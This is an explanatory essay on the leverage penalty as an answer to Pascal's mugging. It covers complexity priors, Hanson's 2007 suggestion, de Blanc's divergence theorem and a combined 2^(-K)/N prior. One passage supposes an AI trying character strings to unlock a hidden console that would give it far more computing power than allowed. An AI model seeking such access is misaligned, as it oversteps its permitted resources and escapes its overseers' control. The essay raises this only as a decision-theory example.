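# The leverage penalty as an answer to Pascal's mugging

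## The mugger's offer and why an ordinary prior does not refuse it

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle in decision theory about tiny probabilities of enormous but finite payoffs. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to save more lives than there are atoms in the visible universe. The promise is almost certainly false. But an agent who multiplies the promised payoff by its probability, and acts on the product, seems bound to pay, because the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt.

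The leverage penalty, one answer to the puzzle, grew out of a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson in 2007. It caps the prior probability of being in a position to decide the fate of N people at about 1/N, so the stranger gains nothing by promising more. The case for such a severe rule rests on the failure of milder ones.

### Expected utility and prior probability

The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, illustrates this with charities. One charity saves a single life for certain. Another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The second saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives in expectation, so an agent who maximises expected utility and counts every life equally gives to it. The same agent would also pass over the certain single life for a 10^−26 chance of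 saving 10^27 lives, which is again ten lives in expectation, but many people balk at that choice.

Each probability in such a sum starts as a prior probability, which is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question. The evidence then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence can be counted in bits, each of which doubles the odds, so twenty bits multiply them by 2^20, or 1,048,576. A hypothesis that starts at about a million to one against therefore needs twenty bits to reach even odds.

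A very low prior is not much of an obstacle when evidence is easy to get, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised the mugging, points out in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Anyone can flip a coin twenty times and write down the result. The exact sequence of heads and tails had a prior probability of one in 1,048,576, yet the person who has just watched the flips firmly and rightly believes it occurred.

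No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, since zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, conclude that any possible hypothesis, however unlikely, must start with a probability above zero. This rules out the easiest way to refuse the mugger, which is to declare the stranger's story impossible.

The usual formal way to decide how far above zero a probability should start builds on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. All three explanations fit what the wearer sees, and the wearer believes the first because it is by far the simplest.

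In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into mathematics. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes his measure as the probability that a universal computer produces some string of data when it runs a program chosen at random. If coin flips choose the program, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n. The probability of the data x is therefore

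P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p in bits), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Short programs dominate the sum, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This complexity penalty is harsh by everyday standards. Twenty extra bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million.

Length here means the length of a program, and the length of an English description is a poor guide to it. "Thor did it" is a shorter account of lightning than Maxwell's equations, but Yudkowsky notes that a program simulating Thor's entire mind would be far longer than one simulating the equations. The mugging exploits the fact that the penalty for length ignores how long a program runs, how much memory it uses and how large a world it describes.

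### The mugging of 2007

Some very short programs compute very large numbers. Knuth's up-arrow notation is a compact way of writing such numbers down. A single arrow stands for exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27. A double arrow repeats the exponentiation:

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

A triple arrow repeats the double one, so that 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3). This is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. Nobody could write it out in decimal, since it has far more digits than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the known universe. But a few lines of code define it, and the complexity penalty for including it in a hypothesis depends only on the length of that code.

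Yudkowsky (2007) built his case on that gap in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The Matrix, from the film, is a computer simulation whose inhabitants think it is real.) When Yudkowsky retold the story in 2013, he changed the threat to an offer, which leaves the arithmetic the same. The stranger now claims to be a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world and many others as simulations, and offers to save 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people from death for five dollars.

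Suppose the stranger promises to save N lives. A full description of a world where the promise is true has two parts. The first takes c bits and covers the laws of the outer universe, the stranger's place in it and the state of mind behind the offer. The second takes k bits and specifies N. The prior probability of the hypothesis is then about 2^−(c + k), so the expected value of the offer is roughly N × 2^−(c + k) lives.

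Yudkowsky grants that c is much larger than the stranger's few words suggest. But c hardly depends on N, because the background story is the same for a thousand lives as for 3↑↑↑↑3. The term k also stays small for numbers of this kind, since going from three arrows to four lengthens the description by only a few bits. If it takes four bits, the probability falls by a factor of sixteen, while the payoff rises from 3↑↑↑3 to the vastly larger 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky illustrates a small probability with a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. The product of that fraction and 3↑↑↑↑3 is still, near enough, 3↑↑↑↑3.

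The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet at any odds. A familiar reply is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward only atheists, so the infinite rewards cancel. Several people who commented on the 2007 post replied similarly that the mugger might kill his simulated people only if he gets the money. Yudkowsky answered that the two possibilities would have to cancel *exactly*. They are different hypotheses with different descriptions, so an agent that really computes their probabilities has no reason to find them equal. Even a difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, is still about 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

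Hiller and Hasan (2023) defend the cancelling reply more carefully in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. They argue that for every fantastic reward that might follow from paying, an equally likely one might follow from refusing, and that the mugger draws attention only to the rewards for paying. They add that a being with such powers would be unlikely to want somebody's wallet, so the request is itself some evidence against the story. Both points seem right about human muggers, but it is less clear that they help an agent who gets its prior from program lengths. If the balance tips towards refusing, the agent keeps its five dollars, yet remote scenarios about vast numbers of simulated people still determine what it does, in this decision and in every other. Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that a negative difference is the same problem as a positive one.

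The problem concerned Yudkowsky because an AI that followed some workable approximation of Solomonoff's method would lack a person's instinct to dismiss the mugger. Its decisions would depend on whatever slight imbalance it found among the wildest hypotheses it could formulate.

Another commenter asked why, if the mugger may make up the number 3↑↑↑↑3, his victim may not make up 1/3↑↑↑↑3 as the probability. Yudkowsky answered that a probability has to come from some procedure, and the standard procedure does not produce anything nearly so small. His post considers a different prior, which penalises hypotheses for the time and memory they need as well as for their length. This would let the victim refuse the mugger, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less memory to simulate than galaxies do. He called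 the idea a hack and ended the post without a solution. Anyone who proposes a probability of 1/N also needs a reason to believe that number, apart from wanting to keep the five dollars.

### A googol against a googolplex

The complexity penalty deals with many large promises but fails on others. In 2013 Yudkowsky compared two numbers that are much smaller than those written with three arrows. A googol is 10^100, or a one followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol.

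Suppose the stranger promises a googol lives. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe has a prior of about 2^−332, and 10^100 is about 2^332, so under that hypothesis the offer is worth about one life in expectation. Each further bit halves that value. In ordinary text, 332 bits is about forty characters, which is too few to describe the physics of another universe and the mind of its operator. If the full description took 1,000 bits, which is surely still generous, the offer would be worth 10^100 × 2^−1000, or about 10^−201 of a life. Five dollars can do more good than that almost anywhere, so the agent keeps the money.

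If the stranger now promises a googolplex lives, the description would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long for the penalty to reduce the expected payoff to one life. That is more than 10^20 bits for every atom in the observable universe. But the actual description only changes the number in the old one, so it might take 1,020 bits instead of 1,000. The penalty then subtracts only about 307 from the payoff's exponent, which is a googol, so the agent pays.

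The complexity penalty lowers a hypothesis's probability exponentially as its description gets longer, so a moderately long description can offset a payoff built by a single exponentiation, like 10^100. Offsetting a payoff built by two exponentiations would take a description about as long as the payoff's exponent, which is too long to be feasible. An agent can think up such payoffs without the mugger, and its expected utility may then have no definite value.

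### Bostrom's version

Philosophers mostly know the puzzle from *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a three-page dialogue that credits Yudkowsky with the name. In it, Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten his gun. This Pascal maximises expected utility, measures it in happy days of life, and values each further day as much as the last. The mugger claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has those powers and will use them to keep *any* promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16.

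The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he thinks the mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping a promise to repay him. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be an even bet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 happy days in expectation. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that the payoff in Bostrom's version is too small to show the problem. A thousand quadrillion is 10^18, which about sixty bits of complexity offset. He would put the chance that a random person is a Matrix Lord below one in 10^18, and at those odds Pascal should keep his wallet. Yudkowsky is plainly right on the numbers. Bostrom's Pascal loses his money because he assigns too high a probability to the mugger's claim, and a more sceptical man would have refused that particular offer.

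Bostrom's mugger says he can deliver any finite amount of utility, and he could have promised more. The dialogue works because Pascal commits himself to a probability before he hears the size of the promise. Pascal is more careful earlier in the conversation, when he gives one chance in 1,000 of getting back 100 livres and says the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) notes that the mugger does not object to this. Hiller and Hasan, who continue the dialogue, have Pascal refuse to quote any odds until he knows what is on offer. In Yudkowsky's version, the probability does fall as the promise grows, but only by a few bits at a time, which is far too slow to offset the larger promise. That makes it harder to escape than Bostrom's version, from which a reader could reasonably conclude that Pascal only answered too early, and that a probability that shrank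 with larger promises would have saved him.

Most replies to the mugger keep the prior unchanged. One is to adopt a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be, so that past some point a bigger promise adds almost no value. Another is to treat very small probabilities as zero and maximise expected utility over the remaining outcomes. A third is to pay the mugger, because even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. Kosonen shows that this view follows from principles most people would accept. The leverage penalty changes the prior instead, and keeps both unbounded utilities and the rule of maximising expected utility.

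## Hanson's suggestion of 2007: few people can control the fate of many

Some readers of the 2007 post wanted the probability to shrink as the mugger's promise grew. One argued that, given what we know about how people come into existence, the chance that 3↑↑↑↑3 of them exist must be about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. This would defeat the mugger, but it is a claim about the size of the world, and a very short program can generate a very large world. Robin Hanson instead suggested penalising the claim that one person can control the fate of so many others.

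### The comment and its reception

In a two-sentence comment, Hanson observed that people had been proposing a low prior probability for states of the world in which many people get hurt. He suggested that it might be more promising to assume that such states have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". On this assumption, vast numbers of people may well exist and may be in danger, but a stranger's claim to control what happens to them is hardly any evidence that he does.

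Hanson gave no formula or proof. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, praised the point and said it was fairly trivial to prove. Yudkowsky replied that he had first thought Hanson wanted an arbitrary penalty on outcomes where many people get hurt, but that Vassar's remark had made him look for a reason. He reasoned that 3↑↑↑↑3 people cannot all have sole control over one another's existence, so the probability that any one person's yes-or-no decision controls all of them must shrink in proportion to their number. He thought this addressed the root of the problem, but he called it a starting point, not a full formal answer, and asked for objections.

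The idea is Hanson's, but the proportional penalty first appears in Yudkowsky's reply. When Yudkowsky gave a longer account in 2013, Hanson commented that Yudkowsky had not misunderstood him at all, though he doubted he had thought much about the matter in 2007. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, but expected people to devise new scenarios that would undermine it before long.

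*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay that quotes Hanson's comment, illustrates it with a threat to 20 quadrillion people. Anyone who met a genuine mugger making this threat could affect more people than Hitler, Stalin, Napoleon and Mao put together. The other 20 quadrillion people don't meet a genuine mugger, so the odds of being the one person who does are something like 1 in 20 quadrillion, which offsets the size of the threat.

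### Counting the deciders

*Pascal's Muggle* makes the argument more precise by defining two terms. A person is *solely responsible* for an event if the chain of causes behind it passes through no more than ten people's decisions. At most ten people can then be solely responsible for any one event. A decision settles someone's *fate* if it matters so much that only about ten decisions of similar weight could determine how well things turn out for that person, to within 50%. Saving a life would meet this definition, unlike doing a small favour. Each person's fate can then be settled at most ten times.

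Yudkowsky states the resulting bound without writing out the count, which takes only a few lines. Suppose that T people exist in all of reality, and that T is finite. At most ten occasions settle each person's fate, with at most ten people solely responsible on each occasion, so each person has at most 10 × 10 = 100 deciders. Now list every pair made up of a decider and a person whose fate that decider settles. The list has at most 100 × T entries. If K people each settle the fate of at least N others, they account for at least K × N of the entries. Therefore

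K × N ≤ 100 × T, and so K/T ≤ 100/N.

K/T is the chance that a person picked at random from the population is one of these powerful deciders. In a population of a trillion, for instance, at most 100,000 people, or one in ten million, could each settle the fate of a billion.

The limits of ten are arbitrary. If each event had one decider and each life had one decisive event, the bound would be 1/N. If both limits were a thousand, it would be a million divided by N. The constant makes no noticeable difference when N is 3↑↑↑3, so it is simplest to write the penalty as 1/N.

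The definitions exclude shared influence. In an election where N people vote on something that affects them all, everyone has some say in everyone else's fate, but nobody is solely responsible for the outcome. The article *Pascal's Mugging* on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's posts, similarly restricts the penalty to a unique position of power over people who have no symmetrical power.

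The count also needs the population to be finite, because K/T means nothing when T is infinite. Imagine an endless row of people in which the first person decides the fate of the first thousand, the second decides for the next thousand, and so on. Everybody then decides for a thousand people, even though each person's fate has exactly one decider. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that scientists have seriously proposed infinite universes, and asks whether a theory of rationality should depend on what cosmologists currently believe. Yudkowsky restricts his bound to the finite case and suggests that if problems arise only with infinity, infinity may be at fault, which is more a hope than an argument. An agent who thinks the population might be infinite still needs a rule, which the count does not provide, for what "a person picked at random" means.

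### How N cancels

Suppose an agent adopts 1/N as its prior probability of being in a position to save N people. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- for a million people, (1/1,000,000) × 1,000,000 = 1 life
- for 3↑↑↑3 people, (1/3↑↑↑3) × 3↑↑↑3 = 1 life.

A fourth arrow would increase the payoff and reduce the probability by the same factor. With the looser bound of 100/N, the product is at most 100 lives, whatever the value of N.

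Saving one life for five dollars would still be a bargain, as the mugger points out in Yudkowsky's 2013 dialogue. But the factor of 1/N covers only the improbability of being in a position to decide the fate of N people. The agent must also consider the probability that the world contains a Matrix Lord who makes offers like this one, which lowers the expected value of paying much further.

To stop the mugger, the probability must fall at least as fast as 1/N. A faster fall would stop him, but *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a separate argument against it. A mugger who wants twenty dollars could ask for a penny 2,000 times, each time offering a correspondingly smaller reward. If the probability falls faster than the reward grows, the agent may accept all the small deals but refuse the single large one, even though the small deals add up to the large one.

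However, the argument does not really favour 1/N. An agent who applies 1/N to each small deal separately values each at one life and all 2,000 at 2,000 lives, but values the single deal at only one life. Yudkowsky's count suggests a better approach, because it limits the total number of people one agent decides for. If the mugger is honest about all the instalments or about none, each instalment has a probability of 1/N, where N is the total number of lives on offer. The 2,000 instalments are then worth one life in total.

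### The size of the world and a place in it

One commenter on the 2013 post thought that the penalty was the correct way to calculate, and that nobody should have left it out. Suppose an oracle says there is a seven-in-a-billion chance that aliens will arrive within a year and appoint a random human as Overlord of Earth. A reader of the prophecy would be wrong to conclude that he personally has a seven-in-a-billion chance of becoming Overlord. About seven billion people were alive at the time, so his own chance is one in 10^18.

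The commenter saw the mugging as the same kind of lottery, with far more people in it. Let q be the probability that the world contains a Matrix Lord who puts the fate of N people in one person's hands. The probability that you are that person is about q/N, so the offer is worth about q lives in expectation. q can be very small, but it need not shrink as N grows. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, q is about 2^−1000, and the offer is worth about 10^−301 of a life.

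The comparison is persuasive, but the oracle says that the aliens choose at random, whereas nobody chose the mugger's victim at random. To infer the probability that he is a decider from the proportion of deciders in the population, the victim has to reason as if he were a random member of that population. This is the self-sampling assumption. It competes with the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain.

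Another commenter suggested that no leverage penalty is needed, because the probability that N people exist must fall faster than 1/N. If it stayed at or above 1/N for every number past some point, the probabilities would add up to more than one. The arithmetic is correct, but it allows exceptions. A prior can give 3↑↑↑3 people a probability of 2^−1000, as long as most other numbers of that size get far less. The complexity penalty produces this pattern, and the mugger can pick an exception such as 3↑↑↑3, which has a short description while almost all numbers of similar size do not.

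Hanson's suggestion lets the agent keep whatever probability it assigns to a world of 3↑↑↑3 people on grounds of simplicity. The agent only has to doubt that its own choice determines what happens to them.

The leverage penalty seems to apply to the victim but not to an onlooker, who decides nothing, so one comment asked whether other people on the street may believe the mugger when the victim may not. It seems they may not either. If ten people overhear each genuine offer, there are at most ten times as many onlookers as deciders, so the chance of overhearing a genuine offer about N lives is at most about ten times the chance of receiving one. That factor of ten is negligible against a number like 3↑↑↑3. A reply therefore treated the leverage penalty as one case of a more general penalty on location, since hardly anyone is even near such an event.

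A lottery example from the same discussion also shows why a claim of great power is such poor evidence. The original uses up-arrow numbers, but this version uses smaller ones. A planet of a trillion people holds a lottery with one winner, and an official visits the winner to check an identity card. On the same day, one person in a million dresses up as an official and steals somebody's card as a prank. There are a million false officials and one real one, so a person visited by an official has about a one in a million chance of having won. If the planet had a thousand times as many people, it would have a thousand times as many pranksters but still only one winner, so the chance would fall to one in a billion. This is the low correlation Hanson had in mind, and it holds as long as hoaxers make up a roughly constant share of the population.

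Another comment connected the leverage penalty with program length. Picking out one person from N takes about log₂ N bits, for which the complexity penalty is 2^(−log₂ N) = 1/N. The complexity penalty would therefore already include the leverage penalty if every position took that many bits to specify. But a special position can have a short description, such as "the person the Matrix Lord speaks to", which picks out one individual in a world of any size.

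A commenter warned in 2007 that Hanson's argument would require a change to Solomonoff's method, which evaluates each specific scenario without accounting for how typical anyone's position is. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky therefore treats the limit on how many agents can have such power as a separate constraint. An agent's probabilities should respect it, whatever the agent concludes about universes, their complexity and its own experiences.

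### From people to causal nodes

Hanson's suggestion depends on counting people, so the mugger could threaten something else. In the 2007 discussion, one commenter proposed a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. A human victim might care about the pigs without thinking that he could have been one of them, and the argument that treats him as a random member of the population would then no longer apply. The mugger could also say that the people in his simulations are quite unlike the victim and know that they are powerless. Yudkowsky considered that reply in 2007 and answered that, wherever anyone has this sort of power, the vast majority of minds still don't have it.

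Yudkowsky's 2013 restatement keeps the tree structure but no longer refers to minds. It uses a causal graph, which represents the world as a network of nodes with an arrow from each cause to its effects. He argues that a randomly selected node in a finite graph has at most a 100/N chance of being in a unique position with respect to N other nodes. "Unique" is again used loosely, since up to 100 nodes can share the position. In the simplest case, one root has an arrow to each of N leaves. The graph then has N + 1 nodes, so a random node is the root with probability 1/(N + 1), whether the leaves are parts of people or of pigs.

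The bound would fail without the word "unique". In a chain of a million nodes, each causing the next, half the nodes have at least half a million others downstream, so large influence is common. But the nodes near the end have hundreds of thousands of causes before them, and no earlier node controls them alone. The penalty therefore applies to control that few others share.

The restatement avoids an argument about which creatures belong in the population. But the agent must then treat its decision as a randomly selected node, which is harder to interpret than treating itself as a randomly selected person, because a single human decision involves a vast number of causes and effects. The restated penalty still depends on how many things the decision affects and does not directly limit the value at stake in each, so a mugger who promises an immense benefit to one person may escape it.

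## Making the sum of expected utility finite

An agent that gives some probability to every describable world must add up infinitely many products of probability and utility, whether or not a mugger approaches it. Under the complexity penalty, that sum may be undefined, in which case the agent cannot rank its actions.

### Why the sum has no value

Prediction also requires a sum over all hypotheses, but that sum converges. To predict rain, an agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of rain if that hypothesis is true, and adds the results. That probability never exceeds 1, so the long hypotheses with tiny weights add almost nothing. Utilities have no such limit, as *Pascal's Muggle* points out, so a hypothesis with a tiny weight can still dominate the sum of expected utility.

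Suppose there is a series of hypotheses in which paying five dollars saves 3↑↑3 people, 3↑↑4 people, 3↑↑5 people, and so on. The first takes 1,003 bits to describe, and each later one takes one more bit. The 3↑↑3 hypothesis contributes 7,625,597,484,987 × 2^−1003, or about 10^−289 of a life. The next contributes 3↑↑4 × 2^−1004. Since 3↑↑4 has more than 3.6 trillion digits and dividing by 2^1004 removes only about 302 of them, the result still has more than 3.6 trillion digits. The 3↑↑5 hypothesis contributes so much more that this amount is negligible by comparison, and the same happens at every later step, so the sum never converges.

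Under other hypotheses, the same numbers of lives count in favour of refusing, so their contributions are negative. One commenter on the 2013 post hoped that the terms would balance if they were ordered in some way. Another replied that no order can work, because a sum converges only if its terms shrink towards zero, and these grow without limit.

Another comment described a case without a mugger. An AI wonders whether some string of characters might unlock a hidden control console with access to far more matter and computing power than our universe contains. The AI would have to decide how many strings to try before doing something else, and the possible payoff would always seem to justify another attempt.

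### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that the trouble is general. His agent and its environment take turns: the agent acts, the environment returns a perception, and so on without end. An environment is a rule that determines each perception from the agent's actions so far, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The theorem assumes that:

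- the agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate
- some program can take the description of any such environment and return a positive number no larger than that environment's probability
- utility depends on the agent's perceptions, and some program can verify from a finite stretch of them that utility will reach at least a certain level, with no upper limit on the levels it can verify.

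The complexity penalty meets the second condition, because anyone can work it out from the length of a description. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) gives a shorter proof in a simpler setting and concludes that a computable utility function gives convergent sums if and only if it is bounded.

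The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. List all programs that try to output a number, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function f can stay above B. If one did, somebody could write a program that finds its own place m in the list and outputs f(m). B(m) would then be at least f(m), which is a contradiction. If f fell below B in only finitely many places, adding a constant to f would lift it above B everywhere, and the same argument would apply. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
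2. Turn each of these programs into an environment. The environment reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far, runs the program to get a number, and then searches for further perceptions that give at least that much utility. The third assumption guarantees that the search succeeds.
3. The second assumption supplies a computable lower bound on the probability of each environment. One divided by that bound is also computable, so B exceeds it infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore offer a utility greater than one divided by their own probability.
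4. Each of those environments contributes at least 1 to the sum, so the sum cannot converge.

Experience does not help the agent, since these environments fit everything it has seen and no past observation counts against them.

The proof is easy to adapt to comparisons between two actions. Its environments deliver their utility whatever the agent does, so they might cancel out of such a comparison. They no longer cancel if each environment delivers the high-utility perceptions only when the agent pays, and some fixed, dull sequence otherwise. Infinitely many terms in the difference between paying and refusing are then about 1 or more, so the comparison fails too.

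De Blanc lists several possible ways to avoid a divergent sum. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions. He finds the assumption that it depends on perceptions the most philosophically questionable, because it is like caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of caring about them. Utility could also be uncomputable, or the agent could consider fewer environments. He suggests that the simplest way may be to use a bounded utility function.

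The leverage penalty is not on his list. It is compatible with unbounded utility and a positive probability for every computable environment, but not with the computable lower bound. Consider an environment that runs a program and lets the agent determine the fate of as many lives as the program outputs. Calculating the penalty requires knowing that output, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce one. A computable lower bound on all these penalised probabilities is also impossible, because it would yield a computable upper bound on B, which the first step of the proof rules out.

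A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* made the same point about priors that penalise long running times, like the one Yudkowsky called a hack in 2007. The theorem does not apply to these priors because no computable function of a hypothesis's length bounds them from below.

### Why 1/N alone is not enough

The sum of expected utility can still be infinite even when the theorem does not apply. With a prior of 1/N, a chance to save N people has an expected value of one life, whatever N is. An agent that considers every whole number N therefore gets a total of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit.

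The weights 1/N are not even probabilities, because they do not add up to 1. Their sum is

1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …

Each bracket comes to at least 1/2, and there are infinitely many brackets, so the weights add up to infinity. If the agent considers only powers of ten, the weights have a finite sum (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9). But each hypothesis still contributes one life to the expected total, so that total is still infinite.

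Yudkowsky illustrates the weakness of the pure leverage penalty with a scene in which an agent puts the probability that the mugger will save 3↑↑↑3 people at exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. Five dollars would then save one expected life. The agent knows of charities that do better, but also likes to do some good on a smaller scale, and asks whether a penny would save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives. When the mugger agrees, the agent calculates that the chance of this is 500/3↑↑↑3 and hands over the penny, which now buys one expected life.

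The smaller deal is still worth (500/N) × (N/500) = 1 life, at one five-hundredth of the price. The agent could keep haggling, since any payment, however small, buys one expected life as long as the promise is for at least one. The agent has not accounted for how improbable the story itself is.

### Does a proper prior solve the problem by itself?

One commenter argued that the probability of N people existing must fall faster than 1/N because a prior adds up to 1. This is correct apart from exceptions such as 3↑↑↑3, but even a prior without exceptions may have an infinite expectation.

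Suppose the probability that N people exist is 6/(π²N²). These probabilities add up to 1, and they fall much faster than 1/N. The expected number of people is the sum of N × 6/(π²N²) = 6/(π²N), which is a constant multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … and therefore infinite. The commenter recognised this and said that a finite expectation requires probabilities that fall faster than 1/N². That is right for a smoothly declining prior, although some priors that fall only slightly faster than 1/N² still give an infinite expectation.

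Yudkowsky replied that differences in expected utility converge as long as the expected number of people *affected by the agent's choice* is finite, even if the expected total population is not. People whose lives go the same way whatever the agent does cancel out of the comparison, however many there are. The leverage penalty restricts the expected number of people affected.

### Combining the two penalties

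The remedy in *Pascal's Muggle* is to apply both penalties at once. Let K be the length in bits of a hypothesis's full description, and N the number of people whose fate the agent would decide if it were true. The prior weight of the hypothesis is then

2^(−K) / N.

Multiplying by N lives leaves a contribution of 2^(−K), which depends only on the length of the story, not on the number of lives promised.

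The last step is to show that the sum of 2^(−K) over all hypotheses is finite. It would be infinite if every string of bits counted as a description, because the two strings of length one would contribute 1/2 each, the four strings of length two would contribute 1/4 each, and so on, adding 1 for every length. The standard solution is to require that no valid description is the beginning of another. If coin flips then choose the bits one at a time, 2^(−K) is the probability that they spell out a particular description of K bits. Since no description is the beginning of another, the flips can complete at most one, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

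| Prior weight | One hypothesis contributes | Sum over all hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−K) | N × 2^(−K) lives | diverges |
| 1/N | 1 life | diverges |
| 2^(−K)/N | 2^(−K) lives | at most 1 life |

Dividing by N stops any single hypothesis from contributing too much, and the factor 2^(−K) stops infinitely many modest contributions from adding up to infinity. With Yudkowsky's looser bound of 100/N, the total is still finite, at most 100 lives. The calculation assumes that the value at stake for each person has a fixed limit, and Alex Mennen argued in 2017 that convergence can still fail.

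Either version of the deal is now worth only about 2^(−K) of a life, so the agent pays neither the penny nor the five dollars.

One reader gave the combined prior a more exact form. A program p of #p bits keeps its usual weight of 2^(−#p), and if it stops after t steps, each step gets an equal share, 2^(−#p)/t. The reader pictured a huge computer that divides its time among all programs in proportion to their weights and restarts any program that finishes. The weight of a step is then the fraction of the computer's time spent on it. In this picture, the probability removed by dividing by N goes to all the other positions the agent might have occupied in the same world. But the equal division works only for programs that stop. Yudkowsky noted that a world with infinitely many nodes would need some other rule for dividing a finite weight.

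### How far evidence can raise the total

The bound of one life applies before the agent has seen anything. Suppose it then observes some evidence E, to which it had given an overall prior probability of P(E). By Bayes' theorem, the weight of each hypothesis h is multiplied by P(E given h)/P(E). The hypothesis now contributes

2^(−K) × P(E given h) / P(E) lives.

P(E given h) is at most 1, so the contribution of h is at most 2^(−K)/P(E), and the total over all hypotheses is at most 1/P(E). If the agent gave the evidence a one-in-a-billion probability beforehand, the total after seeing it is at most a billion lives, whether the mugger talks about a googol people or 3↑↑↑3. The total stays finite after any evidence that had a positive prior probability.

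This is an upper bound, and ordinary evidence leaves the total far below it. A particular sequence of a hundred coin flips has a probability of 2^−100, so the bound after seeing one is about 10^30 lives. But the sequence is equally improbable under almost every hypothesis, including those about Matrix Lords, so P(E given h) is as small as P(E) and the total hardly changes. Only evidence that favours the high-impact hypotheses over the rest can raise the total.

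An exchange in the comments on the 2013 post shows how easily this calculation goes wrong. A commenter described a world in which somebody can build a hypercomputer, a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer, and use it to simulate an arbitrarily large number of happy beings, who all see floating signs saying that they are in a simulation. Such a world seemed only very improbable to the commenter, who thought it unreasonable to treat the chance of living in it, outside the machine, as infinitesimal. Yudkowsky answered that seeing no sign would be enormously strong evidence of living outside. The commenter replied that almost any action would then again have a cosmically large expected utility, and Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a problem.

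If you are in a world where N simulated beings see signs and you see none, the missing sign raises the probability that you live outside the machine from about 1/N to near certainty. But people in ordinary worlds see no signs either. The formula therefore suggests that the hypothesis that you are the rare outsider keeps its factor of 1/N when compared with living in an ordinary world, so it still contributes little to expected utility. The agent must accept that the absence of a sign is overwhelming evidence against the whole scenario. Yudkowsky considered this too, but worried that it would bring back something like the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of births that few people will come after us.

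### Another argument for a linear prior

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also arrives at a probability that shrinks in proportion to the reward, but it starts from the losses of an agent that muggers exploit. A mugger could be a robot running any program, and no method can predict what every program will do. The essay argues that every agent will therefore make some mistakes and should choose a prior that limits the resulting losses.

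If the probability an agent assigns to a mugger's promise falls more slowly than the promised reward grows, there is no limit to how much the agent can lose. It may become more suspicious each time a mugger cheats it, but the next mugger only has to promise more. If the probability of a reward of N is c/N, the expected reward is c however large N is, so promising more doesn't help the mugger. An agent that starts with c too high will pay, receive nothing and lower c until it stops paying, so its losses are finite. Real evidence of a mugger's powers could raise c again.

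The combined prior has the same form, with c equal to 2^(−K). This gives c a starting value, which the essay leaves open, and makes c smaller for more elaborate stories. The essay's argument also concerns one offer at a time, but convergence depends on all the offers together. The essay mistakenly concludes that infinitely many possible offers cannot all have positive probabilities, on the grounds that their total could apparently be only 1 or infinity. The probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … are all positive and add up to 1/2, and the complexity penalty relies on such sums.

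The essay also argues for 1/N by suggesting that the short description of 3↑↑↑↑3 may be an accident of our notation, and that averaged over all possible languages, the description might be as long as the number itself. But for any two given programming languages, the lengths of a number's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the number, as readers of *Pascal's Muggle* explained to a commenter with a similar doubt. And if a number N took N bits to describe, the complexity penalty would be 2^(−N), which is far steeper than the linear prior the essay defends.

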